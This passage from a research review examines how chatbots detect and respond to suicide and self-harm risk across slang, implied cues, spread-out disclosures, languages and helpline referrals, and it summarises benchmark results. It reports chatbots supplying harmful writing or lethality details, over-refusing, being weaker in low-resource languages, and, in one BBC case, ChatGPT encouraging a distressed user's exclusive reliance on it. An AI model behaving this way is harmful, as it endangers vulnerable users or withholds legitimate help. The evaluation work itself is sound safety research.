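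To help explain any loss, researchers could ask the model, in a new conversation, to put each coded message into plain English. If it translated a message correctly but still replied less safely to the coded version, that would be good evidence of mismatched generalization. If the loss occurred only with messages it mistranslated, the more likely cause would be that it didn't know the words. But asking for a translation prompts the model to look for a hidden meaning, which an ordinary chat does not. For open models, researchers could avoid this by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) has already applied probes to self-harm posts.

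The test would also need harmless messages that use the same terms, such as jokes, song lyrics and questions from worried parents. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by showing a helpline number whenever a message contained one of the terms. If the test included both long-established terms and terms that appeared after the model's pretraining data ended, it would show how quickly protection fades as the vocabulary changes. The researchers could publish the failure rates but withhold the messages, because publishing them would reveal which wordings get past safeguards.

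## Do models miss risk that is implied and not stated?

Models miss implied risk more often than stated risk, although the newest models do much better than those of 2024. A model can learn what a slang term means to the group that uses it, but indirect wording has no special vocabulary to learn. Someone who writes that the days have stopped mattering could be suicidal, grieving or just worn out, so some misses are reasonable readings of an ambiguous message. When a model misses a risk but responds well to the same information in a more obvious form, the miss suggests that its safety training was narrow.

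Trained people find implied risk hard to judge too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

### Despair in ordinary words

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSuiMind, a set of about 1,200 messages for testing models on despair that never mentions suicide. The messages are based on a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate themselves and others with life or death. People who associate "me" more strongly with "death" tend to have a higher risk of suicide.

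GPT-4 wrote the messages in steps, starting with a passage in which the speaker identified with death, felt that life belonged to other people, or kept thinking about someone else's death. It then added one of ten distorted habits of thought, such as taking one failure as proof that nothing will ever improve, and a source of stress such as debt, bullying or bereavement. For some messages, it also used themes from real Reddit posts.

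Eight models replied to each message under two conditions. In the standard condition, they were instructed to converse naturally. In the other, they were told that the person seemed to be going through something difficult and that they should respond carefully, but the instruction did not mention suicide. For comparison, the models also replied to 309 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, all of which stated the danger openly.

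GPT-4 then graded the replies. To count as appropriate, a reply had to avoid dismissing the person's feelings, deepening their distress, offering generic reassurance or encouraging reliance on AI. It also had to clearly encourage the person to seek professional or social support. The table gives the percentage of replies that met all these conditions.

| Model | Implied risk | Implied risk, with warning | Explicit risk | Explicit risk, with warning |
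|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 62 | 96 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 43 | 44 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31 | 56 | 42 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 49 | 31 | 59 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 22 | 40 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 34 | 66 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 22 | 41 | 44 |

The rate averaged 34% for implied risk and 61% for explicit risk across the eight models. The warning raised the rate for implied risk to 48%, closing about half the gap. Li and colleagues concluded that the models' main problem was recognizing the cues, because they could write a better reply once alerted.

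The results only partly support that conclusion. The warning included instructions on how to respond as well as what to notice. It also raised GPT-3.5's score by 28 points on explicit posts, where the risk was already stated, and by only 18 points on implied ones. A low score also doesn't mean that a model was cold or missed the risk. Without the warning, seven of the eight models averaged more than 75 out of 100 for the quality of their replies to implied risk, with especially high scores for empathy. Many replies probably failed because they were kind but did not suggest any outside help.

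Llama 3.1 70B gave an appropriate reply to 66% of the explicit posts but only 12% of the implied ones. It could refer people to help but seems to have done so mainly when the danger was obvious. That makes its replies to the implied posts harder to defend, even though a sympathetic reply with no referral might be a fair first response to a gloomy message. However, the two sets of posts differed in more than directness, because the explicit posts came from real people on a forum for seeking help and GPT-4 wrote the implied ones. All eight models are also old by now.

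Even with the warning, the models did worst on messages in which the speaker identified with death. Earlier research links this pattern to suicidal behaviour more closely than any other.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested models on existing messages instead of ones written for the test. The researchers worked with psychologists, practitioners and academics with lived experience. They searched 239,000 user messages in 12 public mental health datasets and selected 2,046 for the main test. They sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. They added risk-taking late, after the experts noticed that the draft list had no place for people who described dangerous behaviour without calling it self-harm.

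Five models answered each message three times, and another model rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that the experts had written for each kind of crisis. Several models were generally reliable when people disclosed a crisis openly. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly and relied on formulaic replies.

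The six categories describe the kind of crisis, not how openly the person expressed it, so they don't show how much indirect wording lowered the ratings. The method may also have hidden some failures, because GPT-4o mini assigned the 2,046 messages to their categories. It had agreed with human experts more closely than two other models did on a smaller sample, but if it misread a hint, the rating model received the wrong category along with the message.

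### A lost job and a factual question

Another kind of test uses messages that contain hardly any emotion. Moore and colleagues (2025) wrote short scenarios based on common mental health symptoms. In one, a user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question that could relate to suicide. According to Peart and colleagues, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the scenarios on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists. Those figures cover the whole set, which included symptoms unrelated to suicide.

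Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* describes a rerun of the lost-job scenario. Rosebud sells an AI journaling app and wanted to know which models were safe to use in it. It gave 28 models five single messages that expressed or disguised suicidal thoughts, and ran each message ten times. The lost-job message produced the most failures. In 86% of cases, the model supplied the facts with no sign of having detected a possible risk. Only Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1 responded properly every time.

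The 86% figure comes from that first round, and Rosebud has not published a newer one for this message alone. Its latest results cover 41 models and combine all five messages. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 6% of replies, Claude Opus 5 in 8% and GPT-6 Astra in 18%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, from 2024. Eleven models failed in exactly 20%, the rate a model would get if it failed one message all ten times and passed the other four. If that is what happened, each of these models consistently fails on one particular message rather than occasionally on any of them.

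Rosebud's scoring automatically fails any reply containing information that someone could use for self-harm, even if the reply also offers crisis resources. A reply that included a question about whether the user was all right and then answered the original question would therefore get the same result as one that showed no sign of recognising the risk.

Is it a mistake to answer the question at all? People who lose their jobs still ask about the city they live in, and most of them are not suicidal. But a model does not have to think suicide likely before it asks how someone is. Let *p* be the probability that the person is at risk, *H* the harm that a caring question might prevent, and *C* the cost of asking it when nothing is wrong. The question is worth asking when:

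*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *H* is 200 times as large as *C*, *p* needs to be only about 0.5%. Withholding the facts burdens innocent users more than a brief question does, so it requires a higher *p*. On this reasoning, a model could reasonably judge that the request is probably harmless and still be wrong to ignore the job loss.

In its example of a user who has lost a job, OpenAI's Model Spec rules out offering sympathy and then giving the requested information. That response is the usual failure on the lost-job test, so an OpenAI model that gives it has not learned to follow OpenAI's written rules.

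The test would show more about why models miss the risk if Rosebud had also asked the factual question without mentioning the job loss. A model that gave the same answer both times probably did not use the context, while one that was slightly more careful when the job loss was mentioned used it but gave it too little weight.

### When the topic is plain but the purpose is not

A message can name suicide directly and still leave the writer's purpose unclear. A student, a worried father and a person in danger might all ask the same question about suicide statistics. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at the non-profit RAND, and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked clinicians to rate how likely an answer to each one was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies, according to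 HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025).

The chatbots consistently answered questions with very low risk, such as those about national statistics, and did not directly answer any with very high risk. McBain called the second result "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025).

Between the extremes, the replies varied. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the questions that clinicians had rated as high risk, the second-highest level. Both ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about how lethal particular methods were. Gemini was less willing to answer anything on the subject, including basic statistics. ChatGPT declined to say where a person with suicidal thoughts could find good support online.

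Some of this variation reflects policy, since developers can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss the epidemiology of suicide. When Gemini doesn't answer a public health student's question, the cause is a cautious rule or over-refusal, not a missed warning. ChatGPT's refusal to recommend support seems to be a response to the topic rather than the risk, and it is much harder to excuse because almost anyone likely to ask that question would benefit from an answer.

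The direct answers about lethality are also difficult to explain as a reasonable interpretation of the questions. According to Peart and colleagues, the chatbots' answers did not become steadily more cautious as the clinicians' risk ratings rose. If a model had learned why the most dangerous questions need care, it should show at least some of that care with questions rated one level lower. The abrupt change is consistent with training that covered the most dangerous requests well and similar but less dangerous ones badly. However, McBain's team tested models from 2025, and newer ones may become cautious at a different level of risk.

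### The same hints, together or spread out

In real conversations, people often reveal distress a little at a time while asking for help with something else. Peart and colleagues tested whether this affects how models respond to the distress. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with whatever is in the kitchen, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, in mild, moderate and severe versions. The signs of depression were withdrawal from other people, poor concentration, loss of appetite, low motivation and trouble sleeping. None of the signs amounted to a crisis on its own.

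In one condition, all five signs appeared in the last message. In the other, the signs appeared one at a time, in every fifth message, ending with the last message. The everyday conversation was the same length in both conditions, so length alone cannot explain a difference between them.

Three community mental health support workers from London helped to design the test, and two of them independently decided what a good reply would do in each case. They expected it at least to suggest support gently. For the most serious signs, they usually wanted it to address the person's safety before the task. Spreading out the signs barely changed their expectations, and only one worker asked for a weaker response, in one of the nine scenarios.

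The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026, and another model graded the final reply in each. The table gives the percentage of replies that met the support workers' standard and the percentage that at least suggested support.

| Model | Met standard, signs together | Met standard, signs spread out | Suggested support, signs together | Suggested support, signs spread out |
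|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 96 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 94 | 57 |

This is the best evidence that the form of a disclosure can weaken protection. GPT-5.5 always suggested support when the signs came in a single message, so it could evidently interpret them. It put the person's safety first 31% of the time in that format, but in only one of 270 conversations when the signs were spread out. Ambiguity can't explain the difference, because the individual signs were just as ambiguous in a single message. The researchers had lightly edited the combined message to make it read naturally, but the effect persisted in all six models when they repeated the signs word for word.

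The size of the drop is less certain. The researchers scored only the last reply, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit. The scripted user also ignored every question about their wellbeing and went on with the task. A person might reasonably stop asking after that, though the support workers still expected a response. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt, so the test was unlike an ordinary chatbot app.

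An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, which the paper summarizes, found a similar result for suicide. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received a user's messages in one prompt and in 50% when they received them over five turns. But the combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, which may have caused part of the difference.

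Mismatched generalization could explain these results if safety training mostly used messages in which the distress was concentrated and easy to see. Competing objectives could also explain them, since a model working on a task may give little weight to a passing remark about sleep. Peart and colleagues point to differences in the developers' published guidelines. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to offer information they would want but have not requested. OpenAI's Model Spec, before its revision in October 2026, put more emphasis on not overriding the user's request. The researchers note that their data cannot show whether the guidelines caused the gap, and both Claude models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out.

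### Distress inside a writing task

Models were also drawn to the task in the largest of these evaluations. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. The variants came from eight developers and dated from May 2024 to July 2026. The evaluation used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude, which made the simulated users more realistic. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

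In Transluce's tests, recent models almost never encouraged or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often than older models did. They improved substantially on models such as GPT-4o, so failure rates from DeepSuiMind and other early tests should not be applied to current chatbots. However, Transluce could test the older models only through developers' programming interfaces, so people who used them in an app may have received different replies.

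The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*.

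A request for fiction is not a warning sign in itself. Novelists write about suicide, and people sometimes use stories to work through painful feelings, so refusing all such requests would block legitimate ones. Transluce classes this kind of writing as a grey area, not as a behaviour whose effects on people in crisis are well understood. An innocent reading becomes less plausible when the character shares the user's circumstances and the user has already described their own despair. A model that misses the risk at that point has the information it needs but fails to connect it to the request.

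Models sometimes detect some danger but still provide harmful material. Axios reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply, with a model urging the user to seek support and then supplying the requested writing anyway. Older systems more often produced the harmful material without expressing any concern.

The company Mpathic tested six leading models with benchmarks designed by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help.

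## Are self-harm safeguards weaker outside English?

Safeguards in general have been weaker in many languages other than English, most of all in low-resource languages, which have little training text. This is much less certain for self-harm in today's chatbots. Recent Claude models give harmful answers to very few direct requests in several major languages, but there is little evidence on how any chatbot responds to a person in distress who writes in Amharic or Bengali.

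Nearly all the tests of slang and implied risk described so far used English. In another language, a model might refuse harmful requests less often, fail to recognize that a message concerns suicide, or recognize it but underestimate the danger. Each of these failures needs its own test because a model can have one without the others. It may read Thai well but have learned to refuse mainly in English, or it may withhold self-harm methods in Thai but still mistake a Thai speaker's despair for tiredness.

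### Refusing harmful requests

In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes a finding by Deng and colleagues that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users were not trying to defeat the safeguards.

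The obvious explanation is mismatched generalization, in which a model applies a safety rule in English but not in other languages it understands. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, point out that developers tune widely used commercial models mostly on English instructions, while the models pick up other languages incidentally during pretraining.

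At least one developer has since narrowed the gap in widely spoken languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's overall handling of harmful requests differed little across seven languages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a separate score for suicide and self-harm. Anthropic sent the model single messages that posed a potential risk, written in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model's replies were harmless 99.30% of the time with no added instructions, as when developers' software calls it directly, and 100% of the time with the instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai.

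These scores combine all seven languages, so they could hide a weak one, but a high average limits how weak it can be. Suppose the test used the same number of messages in each of *k* languages, and the overall failure rate was *f*. If every failure occurred in a single language, then:

failure rate in that language = *k* × *f*

The failure rate averaged 0.70% across seven languages, so even if every failure occurred in one language, that language's rate would be 4.9%. Any gap between English and the other six languages must therefore be fairly small for single messages of the kind Anthropic tested.

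All seven languages have tens of millions of speakers or more, and Anthropic's figure cannot be applied to languages with far less training text. "Harmless" also means only that a reply did not facilitate the harm. A confused or evasive answer in Hindi would count as harmless even if it offered no help or named a helpline that the user could not call.

Fable 5.1 did much worse in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. It responded appropriately in 60% of them without the added instructions and in 94% with them. Anthropic does not state the language of these conversations, so there is no evidence on the effect of language in the setting where the model was weakest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similarly difficult tests, in which the danger is clear only from the whole conversation. It reports significant gains over earlier models on these tests but gives no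 breakdown by language alongside these results.

Governments have tested language models in more languages, but not for self-harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise in ten languages, with participants from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and France. The exercise covered five categories of harm, none of which was self-harm.

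Recent research on other kinds of harm suggests that the gap has not closed everywhere. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models that could fetch web pages, separately varying the language of the user's request, the page and the required answer across seven languages. On average, the models fetched a page for 67.4% of harmful requests in languages other than English, compared with 46.9% in English. Every model's average was higher outside English.

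The researchers also examined what the models wrote, because fetching a page is only a step towards a harmful answer. In four commercial models, requiring an answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful replies from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly in Chinese and Hindi. Translating the page alone made no consistent difference, so the language of the conversation seems to matter more than the language of the page. A person in distress usually writes and receives replies in the same language, so both effects could apply, though the study did not test self-harm separately.

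The same researchers found that some of the harmless replies were real refusals, while others cited a language difficulty and changed the subject, or were unusable. If a safety score counts all of these as successes, a model will look safer in languages it handles poorly.

The alphabet people use to type a language may also matter. In *Differences in Safety Risks across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that a health chatbot's safeguards failed most often in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet and less often in Spanish and English. They also failed less often for self-harm than for violence. The language ranking combines results for self-harm, violence and drug abuse, and the researchers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary users.

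However, many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters without trying to evade anything. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study by Khullar and colleagues in which models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 judged the urgency of real health messages in six South Asian languages. The models did worse on messages written in Latin letters.

### Detecting suicidal meaning

A model cannot respond well to a suicidal message in Arabic if it doesn't recognize the message as suicidal. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on eight sets of social media and blog posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Native users of each language wrote the posts, which is a strength because many multilingual tests are translated from English.

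Four of the datasets cover suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The Bengali and Russian sets, a second Arabic set and a second Thai set cover only depression. The models had to decide whether each post showed signs of the condition. They did this with no examples, with five examples, and with a prompt that told them to reason step by step and pay attention to emotion.

The researchers also made a second version of every dataset by using a translation model from Meta to turn each post into English and then back into its original language. A back-translated Arabic post is still in Arabic but has lost some of its original wording. The table gives F1 scores for detecting suicidal thoughts using step-by-step reasoning, next to the best score from the earlier paper that introduced each dataset.

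| Language | Earlier classifier | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, back-translated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Thai | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On original posts, two now-old models did nearly as well as specialized classifiers, or better, in most cases, so they could evidently recognize a lot of suicidal language outside English. GPT-4o scored lower without examples or step-by-step reasoning, from 0.75 in Spanish to 0.86 in Portuguese, and even that prompt specified what to look for.

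Smaller open models were much less reliable. Ministral 8B scored 0.23 in Spanish and 0.26 in Thai when given no examples. A charity that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or protect privacy could get far worse detection than these GPT-4o scores suggest.

The study cannot show that detection is worse than in English, because it included no English posts. It can't reliably rank the other languages either, because the datasets differed in size, from 1,068 Spanish posts to 14,576 Arabic ones, and in how people labelled them. Nearly every model scored lower on the Spanish posts than on the Thai ones, even though Spanish has far more training text. Experts labelled the Portuguese posts but not the Thai posts about suicide. Inconsistent labels would lower a model's score even if it classified every post correctly.

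Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.91 on depression in Bengali and 0.85 in Russian, so the amount of text available in a language does not alone determine how well a model detects distress.

Training on posts from each dataset helped some of the weaker models. The score of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, rose from 0.41 to 0.62 on the Spanish suicide posts and from 0.73 to 0.88 on the Arabic ones, but hardly changed on the Thai ones. Part of the improvement may have come from learning how each dataset's annotators applied their labels, but the gains suggest that the low scores were not entirely due to an inability to read the language.

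Back-translation lowered nearly every score in Raihan and colleagues' study. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 0.06 on all eight datasets. These uniform losses don't support their claims that Spanish and Arabic suffered most and that the losses were connected to translation quality. Back-translation preserved the meaning of the Portuguese posts far better than that of the Spanish ones, with similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.36. Identical losses from such unequal translations are odd, so another study needs to confirm the size of the drop.

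The direction of the effect is plausible, and it matters because much multilingual safety work depends on translation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that newer safety filters cover up to 119 languages, but that their training data rely substantially on machine-translated English. A filter trained on such data may recognize the Thai translation of an English phrase about suicide but miss the phrase a Thai teenager would use. A test translated from English would not reveal this problem, because it would contain no phrases that originated in Thai.

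Translation can also make a test too hard by garbling the message. A low score on translated text may therefore reflect a bad translation rather than a weak safeguard, and only people fluent in the language can tell which.

### Judging how serious a message is

A model may detect that someone is depressed but rate the depression as milder in one language than in another. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) tests for this effect in English and Chinese. Both languages have plenty of training text, so a lack of data alone is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

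They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, social media posts in English and in Chinese translation. The models rated each post as showing minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. Each model rated every post 30 times in each language, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. They coded the four levels from 0 to 3 and calculated the error for each post:

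error = predicted severity − labelled severity

A severe post (3) that the model rated as mild (1) has an error of 1 − 3 = −2. A negative error means that the model underestimated the severity.

Accuracy was poor in both languages and nearly the same. GPT-4o judged 45% of the posts correctly in English and 43% in Chinese, and Qwen3 judged 45% and 42% correctly. But both models underestimated more posts in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17.

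The shift was largest for posts about moderate and severe depression, where underestimating the problem does the most damage. A safety team that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a gap of one to three percentage points and might have decided it was harmless.

Xu and Hu suspect that a prompt's language activates social attitudes found in training text in that language. Chinese text, for example, may more often associate mental illness with shame. To test this, they gave two models standard questionnaires about stigma, asking each item 100 times in each language. Both models generally gave more stigmatizing answers in Chinese. On a questionnaire about the shame of seeking psychological help, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English.

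They also asked the models to find stigmatizing remarks in conversations with a chatbot. Qwen3 caught 55% of them in English but 44% in Chinese. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 47% to 43%.

This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but the study did not show that a model's answers about stigma caused it to underestimate depression. Translation could have weakened some of the posts, although the results pointed in the same direction when the researchers used a different translation process. The study also did not include posts written by Chinese speakers. Earlier research suggests that people in China may describe distress more through physical symptoms, and testing a model on translated English posts cannot show how it handles such descriptions.

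The study collected ratings related to depression and did not examine suicide or chatbots' replies. But if a chatbot offers a helpline only above some level of concern, a slightly lower rating could stop it from offering one.

Two other findings suggest that models' judgements also differ in languages other than Chinese. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who found that models' safety judgements varied sharply between translations of the same content in twelve Indic languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that De Wynter and colleagues used models to evaluate text in 28 languages and found that the models had difficulty with harm that depends on context. Automated judges that grade chatbots' replies could have the same weakness.

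A model's general manner can also vary by language. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, in The Week, describes Anthropic's comparison of more than 300,000 anonymized conversations from two weeks in May 2026, across the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The Decoder reports that Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic suggested that uneven training data and each language's conversational norms might explain the differences. The study did not measure replies to people at risk, but deference could be dangerous if it made a model slower to question a suicidal person's reasoning.

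Ticona and Anastasopoulos found the largest differences in severity ratings across languages, in a test about disasters. They used ChatGPT to generate 100 short English scenarios at six levels of urgency, then used a translation model to translate them into 29 other languages. Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, rated the urgency of each scenario using instructions that were also translated.

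One scenario described a major gas leak in a residential area that required immediate evacuation. The table gives the model's rating in six languages.

| Language | Urgency rating |
|---|---|
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Latin American Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not Urgent |

Poor translation probably caused some of this. The Chinese version, for example, refers to a leak of "atmosphere" instead of gas, which sounds stranger and less alarming. Llama 3.2 also officially supports only eight languages, and in more than half of the 30 tested it failed to give a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios. The result is a reason not to use a small model for emergencies in languages it handles poorly, but it doesn't show how a leading chatbot would judge a suicidal message.

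The errors also went in both directions. About half of the scenarios that the model rated "Medium" in English moved up to "High" in translation. A self-harm safeguard with errors like these would refuse too often or raise unnecessary alarms for some speakers and miss danger for others.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos say that human raters, unlike the model, were consistent across languages. They recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each person rated half of the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. Because nobody rated the same scenario in both languages, a change in its rating could reflect a different person as easily as a different language. The human ratings also changed in translation, with two-thirds of the scenarios rated "Very Low" in English becoming "Low".

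Translating a user's message into English before checking it may not fully solve these problems. The translation models in the study worked better into English than from it, but the best score for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, was about 33 out of 100 into English and 17 from English. The researchers treat anything below 20 as a substantial loss of information. A system that detected a Tigrinya speaker's distress through translation might still be unable to reply intelligibly.

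### A conversation in Russian

In November 2025, the BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* described Viktoria, a 20-year-old who had moved from Ukraine to Poland with her mother after the Russian invasion of 2022. She was homesick and her mental health was getting worse. In the summer of 2025, she talked to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day. She was discharged from hospital without access to a psychiatrist, and in July she began to discuss suicide with the chatbot.

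ChatGPT gave Viktoria no contact details for emergency services, did not recommend professional help or suggest that she talk to her mother, and repeatedly urged her to keep writing to it. Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the transcripts appeared to show the chatbot encouraging an exclusive relationship that pushed aside family and other support. Viktoria eventually showed the messages to her mother and agreed to see a psychiatrist. She told the BBC that her health had improved.

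OpenAI's support team told her mother that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable" and broke the company's safety standards. OpenAI later said that the messages came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress and expanded referrals to professional help. Four months after the family complained, OpenAI had not told them what its investigation found.

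Viktoria's case does not show that Russian was the cause. Russian is a high-resource language, and Anthropic includes it in its own multilingual tests. ChatGPT sometimes told Viktoria in Russian that it must not describe methods of suicide, so its training had at least some effect in Russian, but it did not follow that rule consistently.

The length and intimacy of the conversations could explain much of this. Chatbots also fail in long conversations in English, and a model may be more likely to agree with someone after months of companionship-style chat. To find out whether using Russian made things worse, researchers would need to run the same conversation many times in both languages, using the version of ChatGPT that Viktoria used.

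## Do chatbots refer people outside the United States to services that exist?

In tests from 2025, most chatbots first gave users outside the United States an American helpline or no number at all, and some still gave the wrong number after learning the user's country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since connected their chatbots to directories of local services, but many smaller apps have made less progress. A chatbot can fail to give the right number even when a person states the danger in plain English and the chatbot recognizes it immediately.

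### How a chatbot finds the right helpline

A correct referral takes five steps. The system has to detect that the person needs help, which it may fail to do if they use slang, hints or a language it handles poorly. It then has to identify the person's country, find a service that currently operates there, and check that the service is open and offers help in the person's language. Finally, it has to show the service in a form that someone in distress can use at once, such as a button that starts a call or a text chat.

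An error at any step can spoil the referral. If *r*, *c*, *s*, *a* and *d* are the chances that each step succeeds when the earlier ones have, then:

chance of a correct referral = *r* × *c* × *s* × *a* × *d*

If every step worked 95% of the time, only about 77% of people would get a correct referral.

A company can estimate a user's country from their internet address or account settings, or the chatbot can ask. The language model has this information only if the product passes it on or the user mentions it. Language is a poor guide to location, because Spanish, for example, is the main language of about 20 countries and is also spoken by tens of millions of people in the United States. A referral based on Viktoria's Russian might have sent her to a helpline in Russia, while one based only on her location in Poland might have led to a counsellor who spoke only Polish.

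A chatbot can get a helpline number from its model's training or from a directory. A model relying on its training predicts the digits as it would any other text, without checking whether the line still exists. It tends to produce numbers that appear often in its training data, such as 988, and may garble rarer ones. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that models favoured American resources even though the tests took place outside the United States, and warned that closed or invented helplines could do harm.

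The hotline numbers that chatbots recall can also be out of date. PsyPost reports that in McBain's 2025 study, ChatGPT kept giving an old US hotline number. Callers to that number still get through, but they would not if the helpline had closed.

With a directory, the product looks up the user's country and copies the number exactly, but someone still has to keep the entries current. ThroughLine, a start-up that maintains such a directory, says in *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. The claim is undated and comes from a company that sells an alternative to those websites, but it is a reason not to let a chatbot copy a number from the first web page it finds.

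### Twenty-nine chatbots and one escalating script

Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski tested 29 chatbots for a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. Twenty-four were mental health apps and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each chatbot a series of increasingly serious messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard tool for assessing suicide risk. The first messages described feeling very depressed, and the last described being about to act.

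According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers checked whether each chatbot responded consistently and responsibly, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and made its limitations clear. They rated each one adequate, marginal or inadequate. A marginal chatbot did not intervene well enough but was unlikely to increase the risk. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that none of the 29 chatbots was adequate, 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate.

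Wrong phone numbers were the most common error. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, many of them American. Even after the researchers named the country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the correct local number, Pichowicz said in Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*.

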